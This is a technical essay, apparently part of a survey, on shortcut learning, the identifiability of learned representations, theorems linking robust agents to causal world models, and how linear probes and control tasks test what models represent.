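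Shortcuts can affect medical diagnoses. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that were trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. A token doesn't show the condition of a patient's lungs, but it identifies the hospital, which helps predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

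Current general-purpose models have trouble with medical images too. On the medical pairs in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 was right 39.9% of the time and gave the expected but wrong answer 58.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 36.1% of the time, and the small Qwen3-VL model 64.4%, so size does not explain this ranking. Almost all of GPT-5's mistakes matched the expectation, but that would also happen if the questions left few other possible answers. The comparison does not separate the effects of medical training data or longer reasoning.

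### Cues in text

In text, a tester can change one cue and leave the rest of the prompt the same. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to count the errors in a text, and in one condition the prompt overstated the number by two. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false number in 93–100% of their answers. Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 never repeated it, but they missed two or three errors regardless of the prompt. The false number affected the larger Claude model about as much as the smaller one.

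Trusting a number in a prompt is often sensible, so it is less clearly a shortcut than identifying a cow by the grass around it. Models should follow good cues and ignore bad ones, but this is hard to train. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that consistency training made models follow cues less without making them better at choosing which to follow.

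A meaningless cue gives a cleaner test for shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added a tag resembling a web index number to factual questions during reinforcement learning, so that the tag was correlated with web search. When the tag later appeared on school maths problems, the agent's use of search rose by 39.2 points, although the problems didn't require it. Programming-related tags added to maths questions in training had almost no such effect when they appeared on factual questions. Training after pretraining can therefore create new shortcuts, but doesn't always.

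Increasing scale or adding reasoning may not remove shortcuts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that false statements caused by planted correlations persisted in larger models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems and found that they skipped reasoning steps more often when a shortcut to the answer was available. Written reasoning can't correct a shortcut if the model's answer doesn't depend on that reasoning.

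### The right feature with the wrong weight

A network that follows the background may still have learned to recognise the animal. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 image network pretrained on ImageNet. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 pictures (all but 240). They also trained on versions with other proportions, and tested each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The scores are worst-group accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background or, on grey, for either kind of bird.

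| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The difference between the two columns can reflect clutter as well as a learned shortcut. The network in the last row never saw a Waterbirds background in training, yet it lost 20 points when backgrounds appeared. The network in the first row is a better control, because its 91.9% shows that the birds are recognisable on these backgrounds. The network whose training backgrounds always matched was almost as accurate as the others on grey, but on these backgrounds it scored 53 points lower than the first network, which is worse than chance.

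The network had therefore learned to tell the birds apart but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its output was roughly a sum:

$$\text{score}(\text{picture}) \approx \text{score}(\text{bird}) + \text{score}(\text{background}).$$

Suppose a positive score means waterbird. If a duck contributes +2 and the forest behind it contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network outputs "landbird", even though it has detected the duck.

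Their remedy keeps the features and trains a new final layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been useful for most of those pictures. The method also helped the language model BERT, which had learned to treat words such as "no" and "never" as signs that two sentences contradict each other. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

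Vo and colleagues found a similar gap inside LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model that answers questions about images. A linear probe on its image encoder distinguished four-legged animals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy, and a probe on the last layer of its language model reached 89%. The model's own answers were right only 50% of the time, because it answered that almost every five-legged animal had four legs. The expectation that animals have four legs doesn't fully explain these errors, since the model was only 66% accurate at distinguishing four plain rectangles from five.

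These results weaken one argument for explicit causal representation learning, that ordinary training fails to find the features that matter. On Waterbirds, ordinary training found those features but lacked information about whether to rely on them or on the background. A small balanced dataset supplied that information without a causal graph. Balancing makes the background independent of the type of bird, as an intervention on the background would.

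However, someone had to know that the background was the cue to balance. A hospital that has never noticed its metal tokens would not think to collect X-rays with the tokens swapped. A causal method such as IRM doesn't need a label for the cue, but it needs environments in which the cue's reliability varies.

Reweighting also fails when the network never learned the right feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network, without pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, a new final layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks, but it could when 1% of the training images broke this pattern.

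## When prediction alone recovers the underlying variables

The networks trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds, even though their answers depended too much on the background. That finding concerns one dataset, whereas identifiability theorems state general assumptions under which a network that predicts its data perfectly must also have recovered the variables behind the data. Without such assumptions, a network can predict perfectly and still not have recovered those variables.

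### Different variables behind the same pictures

Suppose cameras at many weather stations take pictures that depend on two hidden variables. $A$ is the station's altitude, and $W$ is how warm the day is for that altitude. They are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them:

$$T = -0.8A + 0.6W \qquad S = -0.6A - 0.8W.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which falls with altitude and rises on warm days, while $S$ has no everyday meaning. Rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance gives independent Gaussians again. A program could therefore draw $T$ and $S$ at random, compute $A$ and $W$ from them, and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so nobody could tell from any number of pictures which pair was drawn first.

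Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem also arises with non-Gaussian variables. For any two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many other sets of variables that have the same joint distribution but in which each new variable depends on all the original ones. One way to construct such a set is to stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the results and undo the stretching. A method that uses only the pictures can't tell the two sets apart, so if its features match one set, they are mixtures of the other.

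Researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to give each variable its own feature. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real processes may have structure that leads some models to the true variables. This works only if the model's inductive biases suit the data, which we can't confirm from the images alone.

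### Known variables, unknown effects

Separate features for altitude and temperature do not show which one causes the other, as with the cows and their pasture. If $A$ and $W$ are the causes, the structural equation is $T := -0.8A + 0.6W$. If $T$ and $S$ are the causes, it is $A := -0.8T - 0.6S$. Both give altitude and temperature a correlation of −0.8. But if heaters set $T$ to 1 at every station, the average altitude stays at 0 under the first equation and drops to −0.8 under the second. People can rule out the second equation because they know that heating a station does not lower its altitude, but the pictures fit both.

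The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this point. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that observations almost never settle all interventional questions, and interventions almost never settle all counterfactual ones. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021).

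One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples concerns a drug. In the records, half the patients take it and half recover, with no correlation between the two. A useless drug would produce these records, but so would a drug that works as follows:

| Share of patients | Takes the drug in the records | Recovers in the records | Would recover if given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Yes | No | No |
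| 25% | No | No | Yes |
| 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving this drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. The benefit does not appear in the records because the patients the drug would cure never take it.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much interventional information an observational description can leave out. In one family of models with $n$ variables, a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, while answering the interventional questions requires on the order of $n^2$ bits. This is a worst case, and ordinary systems may have a smaller gap.

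The theorem does not rule out causal inference from observations. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that observations combined with assumptions, such as a partly known causal graph, can often answer interventional questions. The theorem also limits language models less, because their training text includes reports of interventions.

### What interventions and environments add

Heating the stations would help to separate the two variables, because the temperatures would change while the altitudes stayed the same. Most CRL theorems rely on data of this kind, from several environments in which some of the mechanisms differ. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, compare what different assumptions leave undetermined. Applied to a pair of variables in which altitude affects temperature, three of the results come to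 this:

| Data and assumptions | Feature for altitude | Feature for temperature | Direction of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied environments, general equations | May include temperature | May include altitude | Unknown |
| Varied environments, each effect a smooth function of its causes plus Gaussian noise | Altitude only | May include altitude | Known |
| Interventions on unknown sets of variables, linear equations | Altitude only | Temperature only | Known |

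The middle row is Ng and colleagues' own result. It requires enough environments with sufficiently different mechanisms. It excludes linear effects like the one in the weather example, because the proof uses third derivatives to find the direction, and these are all zero in a linear Gaussian model.

The last row comes from *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026), which recovers each variable up to its scale and label, along with the whole causal graph, from few interventions. For every pair of variables, one intervention must target the first but not the second, and another must target the second but not the first. Thirteen interventions can be enough for 1,000 variables, because each variable can be targeted by a different set of six, and there are 1,716 such sets. If each intervention targets only one variable, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of variables.

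Lee and colleagues' method also needs a change in the noise and data without interventions. It assumes that the observations are a linear function of the hidden variables, which is not true of pixels. CRL methods have recovered variables poorly on real data. A pretraining corpus rarely comes with a list of environments either, but it contains labels, captions and neighbouring video frames, which can supply some of the same information.

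### What next-token prediction determines

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models whose probabilities have the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. The network turns the text into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, and has another list, $g(y)$, for each token. BERT's masked prediction, ordinary classifiers and several contrastive methods have the same form.

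Suppose a second network, with lists $f'$ and $g'$, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two tokens $y_1$ and $y_2$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then agree:

$$(g(y_1)-g(y_2))^\top f(x) = (g'(y_1)-g'(y_2))^\top f'(x).$$

If $M$ pairs of tokens give $M$ independent equations for each network, solving them yields $f'(x) = B f(x)$, where the matrix $B$ is the same for every text. The two networks therefore have the same final features up to an invertible linear map.

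This requires at least $M+1$ possible answers. A classifier that chooses between cow and camel supplies only one equation, which fixes a single combination of its features. That combination could mostly reflect the grass in the background. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 final features and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so next-token prediction can determine far more combinations.

Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences. Before measuring how well a linear map could align two models, they kept only the directions in which the features varied most, because noisy directions can produce high correlations by chance. The last layers aligned much better than the earlier ones, as the theory suggests. The theorem does not strictly apply, since the models differ in width and do not make identical predictions.

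The true variables do not appear in this argument. The theorem holds for a pair of networks in which one has features for $A$ and $W$ and the other has features for $T$ and $S$. It also holds for two networks that share the same distorted function of altitude.

Connecting the features to the world requires an assumption about how the text arises. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Yuhang Liu and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden discrete concepts generate the words. They show that, under certain conditions, a language model's features approximate a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. They support this with simulations and tests on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families. For a story about people in shorts, the features would encode a high probability of sunshine. That probability can be correct even if nothing in the model represents the sun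 as the cause of the shorts.

### Contrastive learning and the choice of pairs

Contrastive training gives related pictures similar features and unrelated pictures different ones. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that this can recover the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. They assume that the variables are spread evenly over a sphere, that the point behind the second picture in each related pair is scattered symmetrically around the point behind the first, and that different points always give different pictures. With unlimited data, an encoder that minimises the loss must preserve the similarity between any two points, and only rotations and reflections of the sphere do that.

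A rotation can still mix altitude with weather. Pairs of pictures can help separate the variables if they tend to differ mainly in one variable at a time, for example when the weather changes but the altitude does not. If changes are equally likely in every direction, as with a symmetric Gaussian, the pairs provide no information about which rotation is correct. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, for variables that fill a bounded region such as a box, suitable non-Gaussian changes identify each variable up to order, sign and scale.

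They tested this on 250,000 computer-generated pictures of an object with ten known factors, including its position, rotation and colour. The table shows how much of the factors' variation a linear readout recovered, and how strongly each factor correlated with its matching feature. The pairs in the first three rows differ by small Gaussian changes in the factors.

| Pairs and permitted features | Linear readout | Correlation with separate features |
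|---|---|---|
| Gaussian changes, features within a box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
| Gaussian changes, no limits on features | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Gaussian changes, features on a sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary image augmentations, features on a sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

In the second row, a linear probe recovered the factors almost perfectly, but most individual features mixed several of them. The box helped separate the factors, probably because its sides line up with the true ones.

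The last row is closest to common practice, where developers make pairs by cropping one picture in two ways or changing its colours. Such training encourages the encoder to ignore position and colour, which are among the ten factors. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between these pairs and the ones the loss implicitly assumes. CLIP is even further from the theorem's assumptions, because it pairs a picture with a caption instead of with another picture from the same process.

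Video frames taken close together can make better training pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues paired outlines of pedestrians from driving-video frames about 0.15 seconds apart. The learned variables had a 79–81% correlation with the separate factors when the loss assumed sparse changes, in which few factors change much at once, and 60–68% when it assumed Gaussian changes. Neither experiment tested causal direction, and the theorems do not show that it can be recovered.

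### Labels and concepts

Training a classifier on class labels can also recover the true variables. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that each class has a centre on a sphere and that the hidden variables of its examples scatter evenly around that centre. If there are enough well-spread classes and no two values of the hidden variables produce the same picture, an ideal classifier's features match the hidden variables up to a linear map. This theorem relates the learned features to the true variables, whereas Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates them to another network's features.

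Intuitively, the classifier must record how close each picture is to every class centre. With enough centres, those distances locate the picture, including details that don't affect its label. On a standard benchmark with known factors, Reizinger and colleagues found that training on simple classification tasks recovered the factors up to linear maps. However, the assumption of even scatter is strong. Within the class "cow", for example, pose, light and ground would all have to vary by the same amount and without correlation.

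Rajendran and colleagues try to recover only a few chosen concepts. They define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the space of hidden variables, so that a picture with variables $Z$ has the concept to degree $\langle a, Z\rangle$. Their data consist of one general dataset plus others filtered by concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. Under their conditions, $n+2$ datasets are enough to recover $n$ concepts up to order, scale and a constant shift. For five concepts in a system with 1,000 hidden variables, that means seven datasets, compared with about 1,000 under standard CRL results.

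In simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight hidden variables, a linear readout recovered 94–99% of the concepts' variation. The correlation with separate features was 0.86–0.98. These results are good evidence that the method works on small problems that satisfy its assumptions.

The evidence from a large model is weaker. Rajendran and colleagues changed the activations of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to make its answers more truthful, which raised its score on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. An earlier method had reached 28.8% while disturbing the model's other predictions less. The experiment assumed that LLaMA represents truth as a direction, so it can't show that pretraining recovered the concept. Rajendran and colleagues argue that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to essentially meet their conditions, but they did not test this.

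Filtering data by a variable is also different from intervening on that variable. Because altitude and temperature are correlated, selecting pictures from high stations gives a dataset with low temperatures, and selecting pictures from cold stations gives one with high altitudes. A model could learn both concepts from these datasets and still wrongly predict that heating a station would lower its altitude.

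### Agreement between models

Some researchers see the similarity of large models as a sign that they recover the true variables. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, although the highest agreement score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

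This convergence is interesting because it crosses from text to images, which Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not cover. But models could converge by learning the same statistics without learning the causes behind them. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument concerns contrastive learners, whose similarity scores approach a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. In the photographs where half the animals are cows and 90% of each species stands on its usual ground, cows appear on grass in 45% of pictures, compared with 25% if animal and ground were independent. That ratio, 1.8, would be the same whether the animal determines the ground or herders choose animals to suit the ground, so two models could agree on it exactly and both mispredict what happens when the pasture turns to desert.

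Different models also make the same mistakes, such as counting four legs on the five-legged animals in Vo and colleagues' images. To test whether models have recovered the underlying causes, researchers need data whose factors are known, such as Zimmermann and colleagues' computer-generated objects, or an intervention whose result the models could get wrong.

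## Whether robust behaviour requires a causal model

A model's behaviour under interventions can reveal causal knowledge without inspection of its internals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. Defenders of causal representation learning can take this as proof that robustness requires causal knowledge. But the theorem holds whatever the agent's training or architecture, so a critic can reply that a robust pretrained model has already learned the causal model implicitly.

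### The decision task and the regret bound

In the theorem's setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility (a numerical payoff) that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The agent may observe some of these variables. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into a decision.

The environment then shifts. Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, such as fixing it, adding a constant or swapping two values. Their set of shifts, $\Sigma$, contains all local interventions on all the variables, every random mixture of them, and shifts that hide some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no further training. It satisfies a regret bound $\delta$ if

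$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \Sigma.$$

Here $\pi_\sigma$ is the agent's policy after shift $\sigma$, $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best possible policy, and $\delta$ is the largest average loss allowed.

If $\delta$ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. The theorem assumes that the decision does not change the environment, as in classification, and that no single policy is best under every distribution. It holds for almost all such tasks. An exception is a task with a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average, because no decision would depend on that variable.

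### How a switch in the best action reveals a cause

Suppose a buyer must order feed for one animal without seeing the animal or the ground it stands on. The right feed is worth more on sand, where the animal can't graze:

| Order | Cow on sand | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow feed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Camel feed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

As in the earlier photographs, half the animals are cows, and 90% of each species stand on their usual ground. The records fit both a model in which the animal determines the ground and one in which the ground determines the animal.

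Now somebody covers all the ground with sand. Let $p$ be the resulting chance of a cow, $P(\text{cow} \mid do(\text{sand}))$. Cow feed earns $3p$ on average and camel feed earns $2(1-p)$, so cow feed is better when $p$ is above 0.4. If the animal determines the ground, $p$ is 0.5 and a good buyer orders cow feed. If the ground determines the animal, $p$ is 0.1 and a good buyer orders camel feed.

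The order shows only whether $p$ is above or below 0.4. To measure it exactly, an observer can mix in a second intervention with a known result. Suppose the buyer orders cow feed. The observer now offers a gamble in which the ground becomes sand with probability $q$, and otherwise the buyer gets a camel on sand. The chance of a cow is $qp$, so the best order switches from camel feed to cow feed when

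$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{0.4}{p}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{0.4}{q_{\text{crit}}}.$$

A switch at 80% means $p$ is 0.5. If the buyer had ordered camel feed, the observer would mix in cows instead, and a switch at 67% would mean $p$ is 0.1.

Repeating this with the ground set to grass shows whether the ground affects the animal. If the chance of a cow is 0.5 on both surfaces, the ground has no effect. Fixing the animal in the same way shows whether it affects the ground. When the observer mixes cows, on whatever ground results, with camels on sand, the best order switches at 62.5% if 90% of the cows end up on grass, and at 50% if only half do.

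The observer needs to know the variables, the payoffs and the buyer's orders, but doesn't have to see an animal or a field. Richens and Everitt extend the method to longer causal chains by starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and working backwards. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations are almost never enough to answer all interventional questions, but good decisions about one payoff under all these shifts are enough to answer them for the variables that affect that payoff.

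### What an imperfect agent reveals

An agent that makes small errors may switch early or late. In the gamble with the 80% switch, cow feed's advantage over camel feed is $2.5q-2$. A buyer who is allowed an average loss of 0.1 could switch anywhere between 76% and 84%, so the observer can only conclude that $p$ is between about 0.48 and 0.53. Doubling the allowed loss roughly doubles the width of that range.

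Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The recovered graph may leave out weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to choose policies with small regret.

Their theorem excludes agents that change their environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction, so its result covers cases such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

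### Many goals in one environment

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals change. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. They also assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

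The proof again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time. The robot can meet its goal in two ways: by pressing a left button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or by pressing a right button and then having it open more than $k$ times. The door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times and a 38% chance of opening more than seven. The best first move is therefore the right button when $k$ is 6 and the left button when $k$ is 7, and this switch implies that the probability of a push opening the door is near 0.7.

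For an action $a$ in state $s$ that leads to state $s'$ with probability $P$, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Ten pushes require a goal of depth 21. For the door, the bound gives:

| Goal depth | Success compared with the best agent | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | At least 90% | 15 points |
| 201 | At least 90% | 4.8 points |
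| 2,001 | At least 90% | 1.5 points |
| 2,001 | At least 10% | 4.6 points |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore have a fairly accurate model, if it maintains that rate on very long tasks. The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. These agents need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive useful bounds on the probabilities from such agents' policies.

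Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. The agents had learned from records of random actions, which are in effect experiments.

This world model predicts the effects of the agent's actions, but it need not represent how variables affect each other at a single moment. For example, it could predict which animal and ground will appear after each action without representing whether the animal determines the ground or the ground determines the animal. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

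*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent has low average regret, and allows the agent to act partly at random or see only part of the state. Even a perfect record of such an agent's choices does not generally determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

### Two readings of the theorems

Each paper by Richens and his co-authors supports both sides. The 2024 paper describes its theorem as a justification for causal representation learning, but also suggests that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn causal models. The 2025 paper argues for building explicit world models, but also offers its theorem as an explanation of how implicit world models could emerge in foundation models.

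*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the 2025 theorem as proof that general agents need world models, then trains a language model to simulate agents' environments. The theorem alone does not justify a separate simulator, since a sufficiently general agent would already have a world model encoded in its policy. Building the simulator needs a practical justification, such as better training or planning.

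The theorems don't show that any particular training method produces a robust agent. In the feed example, a buyer who knows only the original records cannot tell which causal model is true. After the ground turns to sand, ordering camel feed loses 0.5 if the animal determines the ground, and ordering cow feed loses 1.5 if the ground determines the animal. The best hedge is to order cow feed a quarter of the time, which still loses 0.375 either way. More records of the same kind would not help a pretrained model or a CRL method.

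### Shifts that benchmarks leave out

Four local rules can apply to a yes-or-no variable: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two. Ten such variables give about a million combinations of rules, not counting mixtures. By comparison, Taori and colleagues' large study of image classifiers had 213 test conditions.

Benchmarks also rarely hide the evidence needed to classify an image. A cow is identifiable in a clear photograph whether it stands on grass or sand, so a classifier can label both images correctly without information about the direction of causation. The main part of Richens and Everitt's proof hides all the agent's inputs, so the agent must rely on its information about the shift. Robustness on clear photographs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has a causal model.

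Scoring only the top answer loses more information. Nayebi shows that bets at even odds reveal whether a probability is above 50%, but generally not its exact value. Offering the same bet at $K$ different odds reduces the average squared error to at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. With ten different odds and no regret, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

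Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model. Nayebi's results suggest that this part would consist of the distinctions the agent's tasks test, since those are the only ones the tasks force it to keep.

### Encoded in behaviour or stored as variables

A lookup table could satisfy the regret bound in the feed example. It would list the best order for each intervention and each value of $q$, in steps of one percentage point. An observer could work out $p$ from the table to within about one percentage point, even though it has no entry for the animal, the ground or the arrow between them.

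Such a table soon becomes impractical. A causal model of ten yes-or-no variables in a chain needs only 19 probabilities, while the table needs an entry for each of a million combinations of interventions. Limited capacity therefore favours storing something closer to the causal model, but the theorems do not prove that a network will do so. A network could also number the four combinations of animal and ground from 1 to 4, which keeps all the information without a separate variable for either.

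Richens and colleagues acknowledge their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. They infer that a capable network's activations must encode the model too. However, their method compares choices across many goals, so each run might contain only part of the model.

The 2024 proof also assumes a given list of the variables that CRL tries to find, and it does not show that a robust agent has separated them.

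### Whether a pretrained model is such an agent

A pretrained predictor has no goal of its own, and low prediction error does not guarantee low regret. In the two-box game, Ortega and colleagues' model predicted the expert's records perfectly but was wrong about its own choices. A developer can turn a predictor into an agent with prompts or further training, but the theorems apply only if that agent meets the regret bound.

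Current systems can be far from robust. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that plan with learned world models and found that even mild changes to the environment sharply reduced most models' planning success. Prediction error was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. These were research models in controlled tasks, so the results do not show how the largest foundation models would perform.

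Outside the laboratory, an agent often has to work out for itself that conditions have changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish environments that look the same but call for different actions. Suppose a shopkeeper could be in either the sunny or the dull town, and sees the same empty freezer in both. If the best order differs between the towns, a shopkeeper with identical memories in both will order wrongly in one of them. But a note to order more would be enough to prevent the mistake, so the result alone doesn't imply that the agent has a model of the weather. Recovering how the environment responds to actions requires a memory that can also predict the results of many other one-step tests.

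An agent that fails the regret bound may still have causal knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have a good world model but plan badly, and that their method might then miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's activations could find.

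## How probes and interventions test what a model represents

Researchers look for knowledge inside a model by examining its activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. They can read a quantity from the activations, or change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision model represents the animal in a photograph. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled photographs through it, and records one layer's activations for each photograph as a list of numbers, $h$. On part of this data, the researcher fits a readout:

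$$p(y \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Here $y$ is the label (cow or camel). The expression $Ah+b$ gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. The result is the probe's accuracy on photographs not used in training.

That accuracy can be high even if the layer contains nothing about the animal itself. Suppose the layer records only how green each picture is, which separates grass from sand. With the earlier mix of photographs, in which 90% of each species stand on their usual ground, a probe for the animal would give these results:

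| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Held-out photographs of the same kind | 90% |
| New probe fitted to the average colour of the raw pixels | 90% |
| New probe fitted to an untrained copy of the network | Up to 90% |
| Original probe, with both animals equally common on each ground | 50% |

The raw-pixel baseline shows that the animal is no easier to identify from the network's representation than from the pixels themselves. An untrained network preserves some colour information, so its score shows how much of the result requires no learning. The last test shows that the probe was relying on the ground to identify the animal.

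A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't hold more information about the animal in a picture than the picture itself does. A probe can therefore only show that the network has made some information easier to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) accounts for this by measuring what a representation adds to a baseline.

### When the probe learns the task

A flexible probe may also learn the task itself rather than read the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early pretrained language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.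 Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real grammar but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. The first layer gives slightly better accuracy, possibly because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

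Random tags are an imperfect control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy at predicting them dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag every time, which rewards pure memorisation.

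In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The text included the starting and final grids but left out the ones in between, which a probe had to recover. As a control that keeps the structure of this task, they trained a new probe on intermediate grids computed as if the commands had other meanings. In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), they prove that, under stated conditions, if the altered grids are at least as easy to learn as the true ones, a higher score on the true grids must come partly from what the language model learned.

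### Scoring several variables at once

Causal representation learning needs a score for a whole set of variables. A common one is the mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each true variable with one learned feature and averages the strengths of their correlations. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this and other scores on artificial encoders whose errors they knew in advance.

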